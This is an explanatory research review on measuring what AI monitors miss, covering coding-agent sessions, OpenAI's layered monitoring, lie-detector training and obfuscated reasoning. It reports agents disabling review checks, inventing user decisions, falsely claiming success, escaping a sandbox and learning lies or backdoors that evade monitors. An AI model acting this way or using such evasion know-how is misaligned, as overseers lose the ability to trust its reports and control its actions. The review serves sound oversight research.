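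Williams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising deception often depends on the model stating its intent in its reasoning. They also tried grading without the reasoning, using prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error for misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they measured this error against real rates from graders that had read the reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about failures that aren't visible in the reasoning.

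### Judging real coding sessions

In August 2026, another group of researchers used language models to judge 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from their own work. The models were applied to every session, whether or not anyone had complained, while Tang and colleagues had counted a failure only if the developer objected.

They looked for *overselling* and *monitor evasion*. Overselling is when the agent gives the user a better impression of its work than the evidence supports, for instance by claiming that tests passed when it never ran them. Monitor evasion is when the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. They counted a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going live.

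The researchers gave Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, a description of each behaviour with some annotated sessions, and had it draft detailed grading instructions. They corrected the drafts by hand and tried them on 100 randomly chosen sessions. They then read cases flagged as severe, rewrote the instructions where necessary, and compared the results with a small set of sessions they had labelled themselves. Next, GPT-5.6 Sol challenged each severe flag by making the best case that nothing was wrong and then deciding whether the flag should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

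The judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one case of evasion, a project required a second person to approve any change. The agent switched off that requirement, merged its own work and switched the requirement back on.

An overselling case shows why a judge needs more than the reasoning trace. An agent was supposed to ask the user about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had picked a particular option. It then saved the invented choices as the user's decisions. Only the empty tool results showed that the choices were invented, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had no grounds to flag them.

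The researchers prioritised avoiding false alarms among the severe cases. GPT-5.6 Sol could remove a severe flag but couldn't add one, and the researchers instructed the judge to treat uncertain cases as not severe. These choices make the flagged cases more credible but probably lower recall, which the researchers did not report. The 100 random sessions were too few to estimate recall well, since at the reported rates they would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour.

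If every severe flag is correct, the true rate is the reported rate divided by the judge's recall. For overselling, a recall of 90% would imply a true rate of 2.0%, and a recall of 50% would imply 3.6%. The researchers found lies of omission especially hard to detect, because the judge has to check the whole session for something that isn't there. They decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons.

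The rate of monitor evasion also depends on whose sessions are in the dataset. Many sessions had no review rules, so the agent had no review to evade. One user with detailed rules accounted for almost half of the severe cases.

### Random audits

A developer can build random sampling into its everyday monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer system. Layer 0 consists of probes that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activations. Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can reconstruct what happened and run code. For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

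OpenAI sends Layer 1 everything the probes flag and a random 5% of what they don't, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. It includes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. Advanced reinforcement learning runs and employees' Codex sessions skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1.

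In the invented example of 100,000 traces, the detector flagged 969 and missed 526 failures among the other 99,031. A 5% audit of the unflagged traces would cover about 4,950, including 26 missed failures. Suppose the reviewer is somewhat better than the detector, with a recall of 0.9 for open failures, 0.5 for partly visible ones and 0.02 for concealed ones.

| Kind of failure | Missed by the detector | In the 5% sample | Reviewer's recall | Found | Found × 20 |
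|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 27 |
| Partly visible | 300 | 15 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Concealed | 196 | 9.8 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4 |
| All | 526 | 26.3 | 0.34 | 9.05 | 181 |

The reviewer finds about 9 failures. Since the sample is a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, the developer multiplies by 20 and estimates that the detector missed about 180 failures, but it actually missed 526. As a result, the detector's recall appears to be 72% but is actually 47%. The audit is still better than reading only flagged traces.

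A bigger audit would not correct the estimate. With a 5% sample, chance typically moves it by about 60 in either direction. Reading all 99,031 traces would remove that variation, but the reviewer would still find only about 181 failures. False alarms can raise the estimate. If the reviewer also flagged 0.5% of harmless traces and nobody checked its flags, it would report about 34 failures instead of 9, which would imply 670 missed failures.

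The developer needs a reviewer that uses different evidence. If the failures are false test reports, a reviewer that compares each report with the command record might find 95% of every kind. It would catch about 25 of the 26 failures in the sample, which implies that the detector missed 500.

In OpenAI's system, the random 5% goes to Layer 1, which reads the reasoning trace. The comparison with network logs comes only at Layer 3. If a concealed failure looks harmless to the Layer 1 reviewer, the later layers may never examine it. The same could happen to a case that the probes flagged correctly but that looks harmless in the text. The sample therefore tests the probes only against Layer 1's judgment. To test Layer 1 itself, OpenAI would need to send a stronger reviewer a random share of the traffic that Layer 1 clears. Its post lists audits of current internal traffic among its evaluation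 methods, alongside *red-teaming*, in which testers try to defeat the system.

An audit also can't cover traffic that the monitors never receive. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on those tests, so a random 5% sample of monitored traffic would have contained none of the agents' activity. By November, monitoring covered most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments in which models use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

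### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors that search the same traffic can provide an estimate without an audit. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If detector A finds *n*<sub>A</sub> failures, detector B finds *n*<sub>B</sub>, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> / *m*.

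The estimate assumes that B finds the same share of all failures as it does of the failures A caught. This assumption fails when both detectors tend to miss the same kinds of failure. In the example, A is the detector, which caught 474 failures, and B is the audit's reviewer, now reading all 100,000 traces. B catches 524 failures, of which 270 are open, 250 partly visible and 4 concealed. Both caught 343 of these, so B found 72% of A's catches but only 52% of all failures. The estimate is therefore 474 × 524 / 343, or about 724 failures, when the true total is 1,000.

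The size of this bias depends on how closely the detectors' strengths match. Let *a* and *b* be their recalls for a given failure, and let bars denote averages over all failures. For large numbers, the estimate is close to

*N* × *ā* *b̄* / (*ā* *b̄* + cov(*a*, *b*)).

The covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if the failures that A catches easily also tend to be easy for B to catch. In the example, *ā* *b̄* is 0.248 and the covariance is 0.095, which gives an estimate of 724. Failures that neither detector could catch would not add to any of the three counts. If each detector tended to catch the failures that the other missed, the covariance would be negative and the estimate too high.

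Doing the calculation separately for each kind of failure removes the bias where there is enough data, giving the correct 300 open failures and 500 partly visible ones. For concealed failures, the expected overlap is 0.08 failures, so there will usually be no overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

A second detector that catches fewer failures can therefore give a better estimate if its recall is the same for every kind of failure. If B caught 30% of each kind, it would catch 300 failures, 142 of them also caught by A, and the estimate would be about 1,000. Checking the command records of a random 30% of sessions would give this equal recall if those records exposed every false test report. Two monitors that both read reasoning traces probably would not have equal recall across kinds.

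### Planting known failures

Developers can also plant failures in the traffic and count how many the detectors flag. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests similar to this.

The estimate depends on the mix of failures the developer plants. Suppose it plants 60 open failures and 40 partly visible ones. The detector in the example would catch 54 of the open failures and 16 of the partly visible ones, for an apparent recall of 70%. Dividing the 474 real failures it caught by 0.7 gives an estimated total of 677. The developer should instead measure recall separately for each kind to get the figures needed to weight the labelled set.

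Estimating the detector's recall on concealed failures requires planting many of them. If the detector catches 2 of 100 planted failures, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the 4 concealed failures in the log could represent between 57 and 1,600. With 1,000 planted failures and 20 catches, the range narrows to between 130 and 325, without allowing for chance in the 4 logged catches.

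The planted cases also have to resemble real ones, because a model acting as a monitor might treat an obvious test differently from ordinary work. Models are good at spotting tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether sessions were real or tests, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of traditional evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

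More realistic simulations may help. The researchers built a simulator for coding sessions, in which a language model generates the results of the agent's commands. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, a store of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick out the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

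A developer can also look for failures that arise without a script. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that repeatedly change a task or its surroundings to find conditions under which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour. These failures may be more natural than scripted ones, but someone still has to recognise them.

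Replaying a recorded incident is a similar test. When OpenAI ran its new monitors on the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring because of that incident, so the replay is weak evidence about the monitors' recall on failures OpenAI hasn't seen.

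Planting test prompts, unlike auditing stored flags, tests the whole chain from traffic to reviewer. If a developer sends a prompt that should trigger a filter and no flag arrives, something is broken. Routine tests of this kind on Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have revealed well within eleven months that the filters were off.

### Searching where failures are likely

Random samples contain few rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

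OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers, which need little compute, with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluations. The name suggests that a classifier selects promising conversations using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. A reasoning model would then label those conversations, and the labels would improve the next classifier.

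Such a loop could introduce the same bias as retraining a detector on the conversations it flagged. The remedy is again to sample some low-scoring conversations at a known rate.

Suppose a classifier gives high scores to 5,000 of the 99,031 unflagged traces in the example, and these contain 300 of the 526 missed failures. A reviewer who recognises every failure reads 2,000 traces from the high-scoring group and 2,000 from the rest, and finds about 120 failures in the first group and 5 in the second. A random sample of 4,000 would contain only about 21. If the developer trained on the 125 failures without reweighting them, 96% would come from the high-scoring group, although only 57% of the missed failures are there. To correct this, each failure from the high-scoring group should count 2.5 times and each one from the rest 47 times.

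The targeted search finds six times as many failures as the random search, but its estimate of the total is hardly more precise, with a standard deviation of about 104 compared with 111 for the random search. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where the estimate depends on about five failures.

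## Experiments in which a detector or a user decides the label

Audits and planted failures can reveal what a detector misses, but only a training experiment can show how a model behaves after learning from the failures the detector caught. The experimenters also need a way to recognise failures without the detector. Cundy and Gleave could do this in their lie-detector study because the prompts contain the facts needed to check each answer. Their study is the closest controlled test of what happens when a detector influences the training labels.

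### The lie-detector experiment

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 invented exchanges. Each has background facts, a question about one of them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one exchange, an entertainment app's assistant has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the error, and the deceptive one says the system has been working normally. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

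The experiment had four steps:

1. The experimenters trained the detector on 5% of the exchanges, using the true labels. It is a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters.
2. They ran the detector on 58,500 other exchanges and labelled them by the rule described earlier: simulated careful reviewers prefer a flagged lie only about 12% of the time, and simulated cheap labellers prefer an unflagged one 73% of the time.
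3. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then trained it further on the preferences with either DPO (off-policy) or GRPO (on-policy).
4. They put new questions to the trained model, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was deceptive. Its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

The experimenters could choose the detector's recall by moving its threshold. A threshold that flagged 0.1% of truthful answers gave a recall of about 68%, and one that flagged 1% gave about 91%. A recall above 99% required flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

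### Recall, exploration and drift

Before any of this training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector's recall during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly as the detector's recall rose. The trained models were mostly honest when recall was above about 90%, but lied in more than 85% of their answers when it was low. The paper variously puts the turning point at about 60%, 70% or 75%, so it is best read as a range. Weaker detectors produced evasion, since almost all the lies got past the detector used in training. Stronger detectors produced something close to avoidance, since lies became rare, whether caught or not.

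DPO never produced a sudden switch. Lies became gradually more common as recall fell but stayed below 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learned roughly how often the labels favoured lies, without learning which lies escaped the detector. At 82% recall, the labels favour the lie in about 0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 73% = 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. GRPO can instead reinforce whichever wording scores best, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate this difference, because only GRPO uses a separate reward model.

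The third factor was the coefficient *β*, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At a recall of about 68%, GRPO models trained with *β* below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time. As the experimenters raised *β*, the share of lies fell towards zero. At a recall of about 91%, *β* made much less difference, and with DPO it made no significant difference. Very weak penalties also damaged the writing. At *β* = 0.001, every answer followed one template, which began with a remark about responding with caution and went on to vague "initial reports".

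The evasive lies were often vague or indirect. In one exchange, a visitor to a virtual museum asks whether anyone has independently verified a company's environmental achievements, which the museum has made up. The detector gave the dataset's plain "yes" a probability above 0.9999 of being a lie. A GRPO-trained model replied that the goals were part of the company's verified strategies and needed no independent verification. That answer is also false, but the detector gave it a probability of 0.0006. Cundy and Gleave could also lower the score by manually adding words that are common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately".

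Many evasive lies still scored higher than truthful answers. Almost all answers from the model trained at 57% recall scored below the detector's threshold, but often not far below. A developer could therefore catch many of its lies by lowering the threshold after training, though this would also produce more false positives. Lowering the threshold would be less useful for the DPO model, because most of its answers were true and many of those would be flagged.

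### Comparison with the threshold argument

The scores given earlier (2 for an undetected lie, −1 for a detected one and 1 for the truth) imply a break-even recall. If the detector catches a lie with probability *r*, the lie's average score is

−1 × *r* + 2 × (1 − *r*) = 2 − 3*r*,

so honesty should pay once recall exceeds one-third. At 57% recall the average lie earns only 0.29, yet GRPO produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers. The formula failed because it used the detector's recall on the lies in the dataset. The trained model told different lies, which the detector rarely caught, so they earned close to 2. As in the three-option model, what counts is recall on the concealed failures.

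This reasoning seems to imply that training should never produce an honest model, because even a detector with 95% recall misses some lies, and those lies earn more than the truth. Cundy and Gleave think training did produce honest models partly because the reward model could not learn which lies the detector missed. The detector misses about 17,500 lies in the 58,500 pairs at 70% recall, but only about 2,900 at 95%. They tested this explanation with a second reward model, which learned more from the same data because they trained it directly on the scores. It correctly classified about 55% of the missed lies at 70% recall, 35% at 88%, and almost none near 100%. With this reward model, GRPO needed about 75% recall to produce an honest model, compared with about 60% with the ordinary one.

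The drift penalty matters for the same reason. In the earlier formula for the best mix of behaviours, the pressure *t* is 1/*β*. At the experiment's default *β* of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between an undetected lie and the truth would multiply the odds of lying by e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. If the reward model had learned only a tenth of that gap, the factor would be 2.7, and a model that started out honest would mostly stay honest. High recall and a strong drift penalty can therefore produce honesty without removing the incentive to lie, and a reward model that learned more of the gap could lead the model to lie.

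Cundy and Gleave also compared the detector with random review. If 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would require 18,000 careful reviews, including those needed to train it. The average reward for a lie would then be −0.4. The same number of random reviews would catch 15% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, more than for a truthful answer. A developer would therefore prefer the detector. But the −0.4 assumes that the model doesn't adapt to the detector, and a model can't lower its chance of being randomly reviewed by changing its wording. Reviewing a third of all answers at random would remove the average gain from lying, provided the reviewers recognised every lie.

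### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and with smaller Qwen models. The researchers used an on-policy method similar to GRPO and adjusted the penalty so that every model drifted by about the same amount. With a detector recall of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was robust only at recalls of 80% or more. They trained the largest model only once for each setting. The rates aren't directly comparable with those in the first paper, because the new judge also counted misleading omissions.

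Larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the drift penalty kept them near that starting point. This may explain why they did better. Their improvement did not come from reward models that were less able to exploit the detector, because larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly when recall was 80% or lower. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the honesty of the starting model and the quality of the reward model had effects of similar size in most of their comparisons. This is a correlation across training runs, so it only suggests a cause. It also suggests that a large model that began with a habit of lying would do less well.

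The detectors worked less well on unfamiliar text. A detector trained on answers written by other models wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at high recall. For Qwen models, a detector trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at 90% recall. False positives did not necessarily make the training less effective. In one variant, the experimenters skipped the careful review and penalised every flagged answer, whether or not it was true. At recalls of 90% or more, undetected lies settled at about 10–20% of answers, roughly the same as with review. An early test of this variant by Cundy and Gleave had found that lying increased again at the highest recalls, where false positives were common, but the larger study did not confirm this.

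Hollinsworth and colleagues also refitted the detector to the trained model's own activations, but the measured share of undetected lies hardly changed. This is some evidence against Nanda's expectation that, after training a model against a fixed probe, a developer could probably train a new probe that works.

High recall on prepared lies may not carry over to lies that a model tells spontaneously. The paper gives three examples of Llama models answering deceptively without being instructed to. In one, an assistant told the coordinator of a food programme that it was meeting 82% of its commitments, though the last delivery had contained only 60% of the promised supplies. The detector gave this answer a lie probability of 0.16 and the truthful version 0.20. It missed the other two lies as well. Three examples are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate how a detector with 99% recall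 on test lies could be much weaker in deployment.

### Differences from a deployment log

In both studies, the lie is the answer itself, so a model had to find a new way to mislead the user in order to evade detection. Leaving an admission out of a reasoning trace may be easier, but neither study trained reasoning models.

The detector reads activations, but in one respect it worked like a text classifier. The experimenters computed its scores by passing each answer through the original model, whichever model had written it. Changes in the trained model's internal states could not affect those scores, so that model could evade the detector only by changing its words.

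The labels also reward lying more consistently than a real log probably would, because every training pair contains a lie and the cheap labeller usually prefers an uncaught one. In a log, failures may be rare, and developers may discard unflagged failures instead of rewarding them, in which case the pressure to evade detection should be weaker than in DolusChat. A false report of passing tests is closer to the experiment, since users like to hear that tests passed, but a security hole that nobody notices earns the agent no extra approval.

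On the other hand, the experimenters had advantages that developers lack. They knew the true label of every answer, so they could set the detector's recall precisely. In the main experiments, the detector's training examples also came from the same dataset as the answers it judged. The experimenters studied only one kind of failure. A monitor with 90% recall on open misreports and 2% on concealed ones would act like the strong detector on the first kind and the weak detector on the second, and its average recall would not predict the outcome.

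### Human evaluators as detectors

Two studies from 2024 had already shown that models can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the people who judge them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates human judgments. It trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

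Wen and colleagues found that training the model made evaluators more likely to approve its outputs but barely made those outputs more correct. They also report how often evaluators approved wrong answers. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the evaluators' recall for errors.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Recall for errors before | Recall after |
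|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Questions | Public votes comparing chatbots | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

This is evasion, because the errors were about as common as before but harder to notice. On the questions, evaluators chose between two answers, so random guessing would have caught half the errors. After the model was trained, they caught fewer than half. They still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly more time than before on programs, so they were not trying less hard.

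The trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, though training had not used the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models improved at the task, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding something other than correctness, not from reinforcement learning in general.

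They also tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model. Like the result on spontaneous lies above, this is a reason to doubt recall figures based on failures that someone produced on purpose.

### Simulated users and a filter

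Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. (This is not the OpenAI forecasting work by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues.) In each round, the current model talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

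One of their settings closely resembles the false test report. A user asks an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the booking succeeded.

The experimenters then used GPT-4o-mini to read each conversation and filter harmful ones out of the training data. The model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It learned to evade the filter even though the filter never penalised it directly, because repeated filtering and retraining selected behaviour that both pleased users and passed the filter.

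Stricter filters did not reliably solve the problem. The experimenters tried a more detailed set of principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Each helped in some settings, but none was best overall. In conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained.

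Harmful behaviour can also be concentrated in a small part of the traffic. In one experiment, 2% of simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. User complaints would not have revealed the problem either, because the affected users approved of the answers.

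Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect on harmful advice in this setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. They did improve scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen progress. Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to reason before answering. Its reasoning traces nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, although training had not involved any. A monitor looking for an admission of bad intent would have found one in only a few traces.

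These users were language models, and the experimenters designed some of them to reward behaviour that few real people would. But OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, whose training included a reward based on real users' ratings, shows that related problems can reach a released product.

### Fixes tested on other examples

If training on labelled failures also reduces unlabelled ones, a biased log may do little harm. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception, flattery and claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small model's results on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them.

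The scoring discouraged narrow fixes. For each benchmark, the experimenters measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They then combined these shares using the geometric mean, so an agent could score well only by improving on every benchmark. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero because the shares are multiplied together.

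For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods worked on larger models too, and reduced the failure in almost all of the automated audits, in which another model tries to provoke it over several turns. These results are evidence of avoidance within each type of failure. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the fix was narrow. A log made up largely of open failures may resemble the single benchmark more than the varied set, though it can also contain more variety than a benchmark written in one format.

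Chen and colleagues tested each fix only on new examples of the same failure. Their benchmarks also score failures by known criteria, so the study doesn't show what happens when a detector systematically misses part of the problem. A developer could use the geometric mean to check that training had reduced both open and partly visible misreports, but the check would not cover concealed misreports if the developer had no examples of them to score.

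Fixing one failure can make another worse. The experimenters cite evidence that training a model to answer more consistently can strengthen its existing bad tendencies. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore had the agent address all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The earlier calculation with repeated rounds would predict that concealed failures return during such training.

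In simulated-user experiments, Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour consistently carried over from its training setting to related situations, and often to quite different ones. This suggests that a single habit can produce several kinds of failure, as a broad fix would require, but it does not show that correcting the visible failures removes the habit. To test that, an experimenter could train one coding agent only on misreports that it admits in its traces, train another on a representative sample, and compare both agents' reports with their command records.

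## Experiments in which the reasoning trace is penalised

The lie-detector studies did not train reasoning models, so they could not test whether a penalty changes what a model writes in its trace. Other experiments have tested this.

### Penalties on the trace itself

*CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes coding experiments in which Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning. The penalty removed some cheating at low pressure (avoidance) and hid it at high pressure (evasion). *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites this work and four other papers as evidence that pressure from a monitor can make reasoning less revealing.

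*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out a framework for deciding when developers can optimise reasoning without making it much harder to read (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). According to Yan and Hewitt, the paper shows that reasoning can become obscured when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output.

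In the test-report example, the reward and the penalty conflict if the agent is rewarded for every report of passing tests and penalised for every trace that mentions skipping them. When the code is broken, an honest report loses the reward, and a false report is penalised if the trace mentions the skipped tests. The agent avoids both losses only by reporting falsely and leaving the skipped tests out of its trace. The conflict would disappear if the scoring procedure ran the tests itself. A rule that the agent must reason in English would probably have no bearing on the tests. A penalty based on a failure-labelled log is therefore riskiest for failures that the rest of training still rewards, and the log doesn't show which failures those are.

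*Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning* gives the strongest evidence that evasion can be hard to learn. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve programming-contest problems while planting a *backdoor*, a deliberate flaw that someone could exploit later. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to get its backdoors past monitors.

The model learned to evade a monitor that read only its reasoning and, separately, one that read only its code. When it faced both, the reasoning that helped it plant backdoors also alerted the reasoning monitor. Since even deliberate training had failed, the researchers thought it highly unlikely that models of that generation would learn such subtle reasoning by accident. They did not conclude that developers can safely train against reasoning monitors, because companies use far more computing power for reinforcement learning than the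 researchers did.

In the discussion of the study, one reader objected that the monitor had been given much of the instruction telling the model to misbehave, which indicated what to look for. A monitor in ordinary use has to look for many kinds of misconduct at once. The same reader thought that backdoors are easier to verify than sandbagging, where a monitor may have little evidence once the model stops stating its choice.

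The result is less reassuring for a log labelled by a single detector, because the model beat each monitor when it was used alone. The result also comes from a task that benefits from reasoning. Shah and Farquhar argue that traces tend to be unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model can get the answer without the reasoning, and should be informative on hard ones. By that argument, traces should be more informative about planting a subtle backdoor, which is hard, than about not running the test suite, which is easy.

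### Labels that depend only on the output

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by leaving the trace alone and penalising only the output. But the model writes both, and standard reinforcement learning updates both. Let *c* be the trace, *o* the output and *q* the prompt. The probability of a whole attempt is the probability of the trace multiplied by the probability of the output given that trace, so the policy-gradient update described earlier splits into two terms:

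*A* × [∇ log π(*c* | *q*) + ∇ log π(*o* | *c*, *q*)].

The score *A* multiplies both terms, even when it is computed only from the output. If traces that mention skipped tests are more likely to lead to reports that users complain about, training makes those traces rarer even though nobody graded them.

The trace and the output are also connected more directly, because the same weights produce both. A model that learns to avoid certain statements in its answers may therefore stop making them in its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt attribute this explanation to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, by Drori and colleagues.

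Each route has a possible remedy, but neither remedy would be complete alone. The developer could apply the output penalty only to the second term, so that it no longer acts directly on the trace, but the same weights would still produce both the trace and the output. Alternatively, separate models could write the trace and the output, but the one that writes the trace might still be trained on the output's score.

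Labels from content filters and user complaints usually apply to outputs. A developer who trains only on those labels could therefore lower the recall of a monitor that reads traces, even without training against it. If that monitor labels the next log, it will label a smaller share of the remaining failures.

A trace can also be uninformative without spillover from labels. Yan and Hewitt trained models without a monitor. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy of a model on a correct reward and another on a flawed one that rewarded the wrong output, then gave both copies the same test prompts. They used three models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

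In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward was higher for responses that exceeded it. In the judging task, the model scored two answers that people had rated equally good, one by Gemini and one by Claude, and the flawed reward was higher when the model favoured Gemini's. In the coding task, the flawed reward was higher for programs that passed some tests but failed at least one.

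Models trained on the flawed rewards produced the wrong kind of output 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the copies trained on correct rewards. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt, the stated aim and the trace, and flagged only 18% of the bad outputs. The traces mostly discussed the task as the prompt described it. In some coding runs, the reasoning also shrank to a few uninformative words.

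Replacing GPT-4.1 mini, an older and weaker monitor, with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the monitoring scores by only about 0.1 on average. In the judging task, GPT-5.6 Luna caught no more cases because the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer, a problem that a better monitor could not have solved.

In most of these results, models learn to cheat without the cheating ever becoming visible. The paper's title instead suggests that visible cheating becomes hidden. The effect on a log is similar, since the monitor misses most of the failures in both cases.

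The flawed rewards also contradicted their tasks more openly than most flawed rewards do. An incomplete test suite would still reward a correct program, but this coding reward gave nothing to a program that passed every test. To see whether this mattered, the experimenters removed the word limit from the prompt in the length task. The average score for telling the two copies apart fell from 0.32 to 0.23, so the problem didn't depend on the reward contradicting an explicit instruction. However, the result varied by model, and one of the three became easier to monitor.

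### Training a model to state what it is rewarded for

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that doesn't require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward. During the first training run, they stored the model's outputs on 50 held-out prompts, along with the rewards. They then showed another language model the outputs for the five prompts where rewards had varied most, and asked for eight guesses at what the reward favoured. They tried adding each guess to the original model's prompt and kept the one that increased its reward most.

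Next, they trained the original model again. The model saw the description of the reward in half of its attempts at each prompt. It learned from all of the attempts as though the description had been absent, so traces that stated the real aim became more likely on ordinary prompts.

The table gives averages over the three models. To calculate the monitor's score, we multiply the share of traces it flagged among those from models trained on the flawed reward by the share it did not flag among those from models trained on the correct reward.

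| Task | Bad outputs, first run | Bad outputs, with descriptions | Monitor's score, first run | Monitor's score, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

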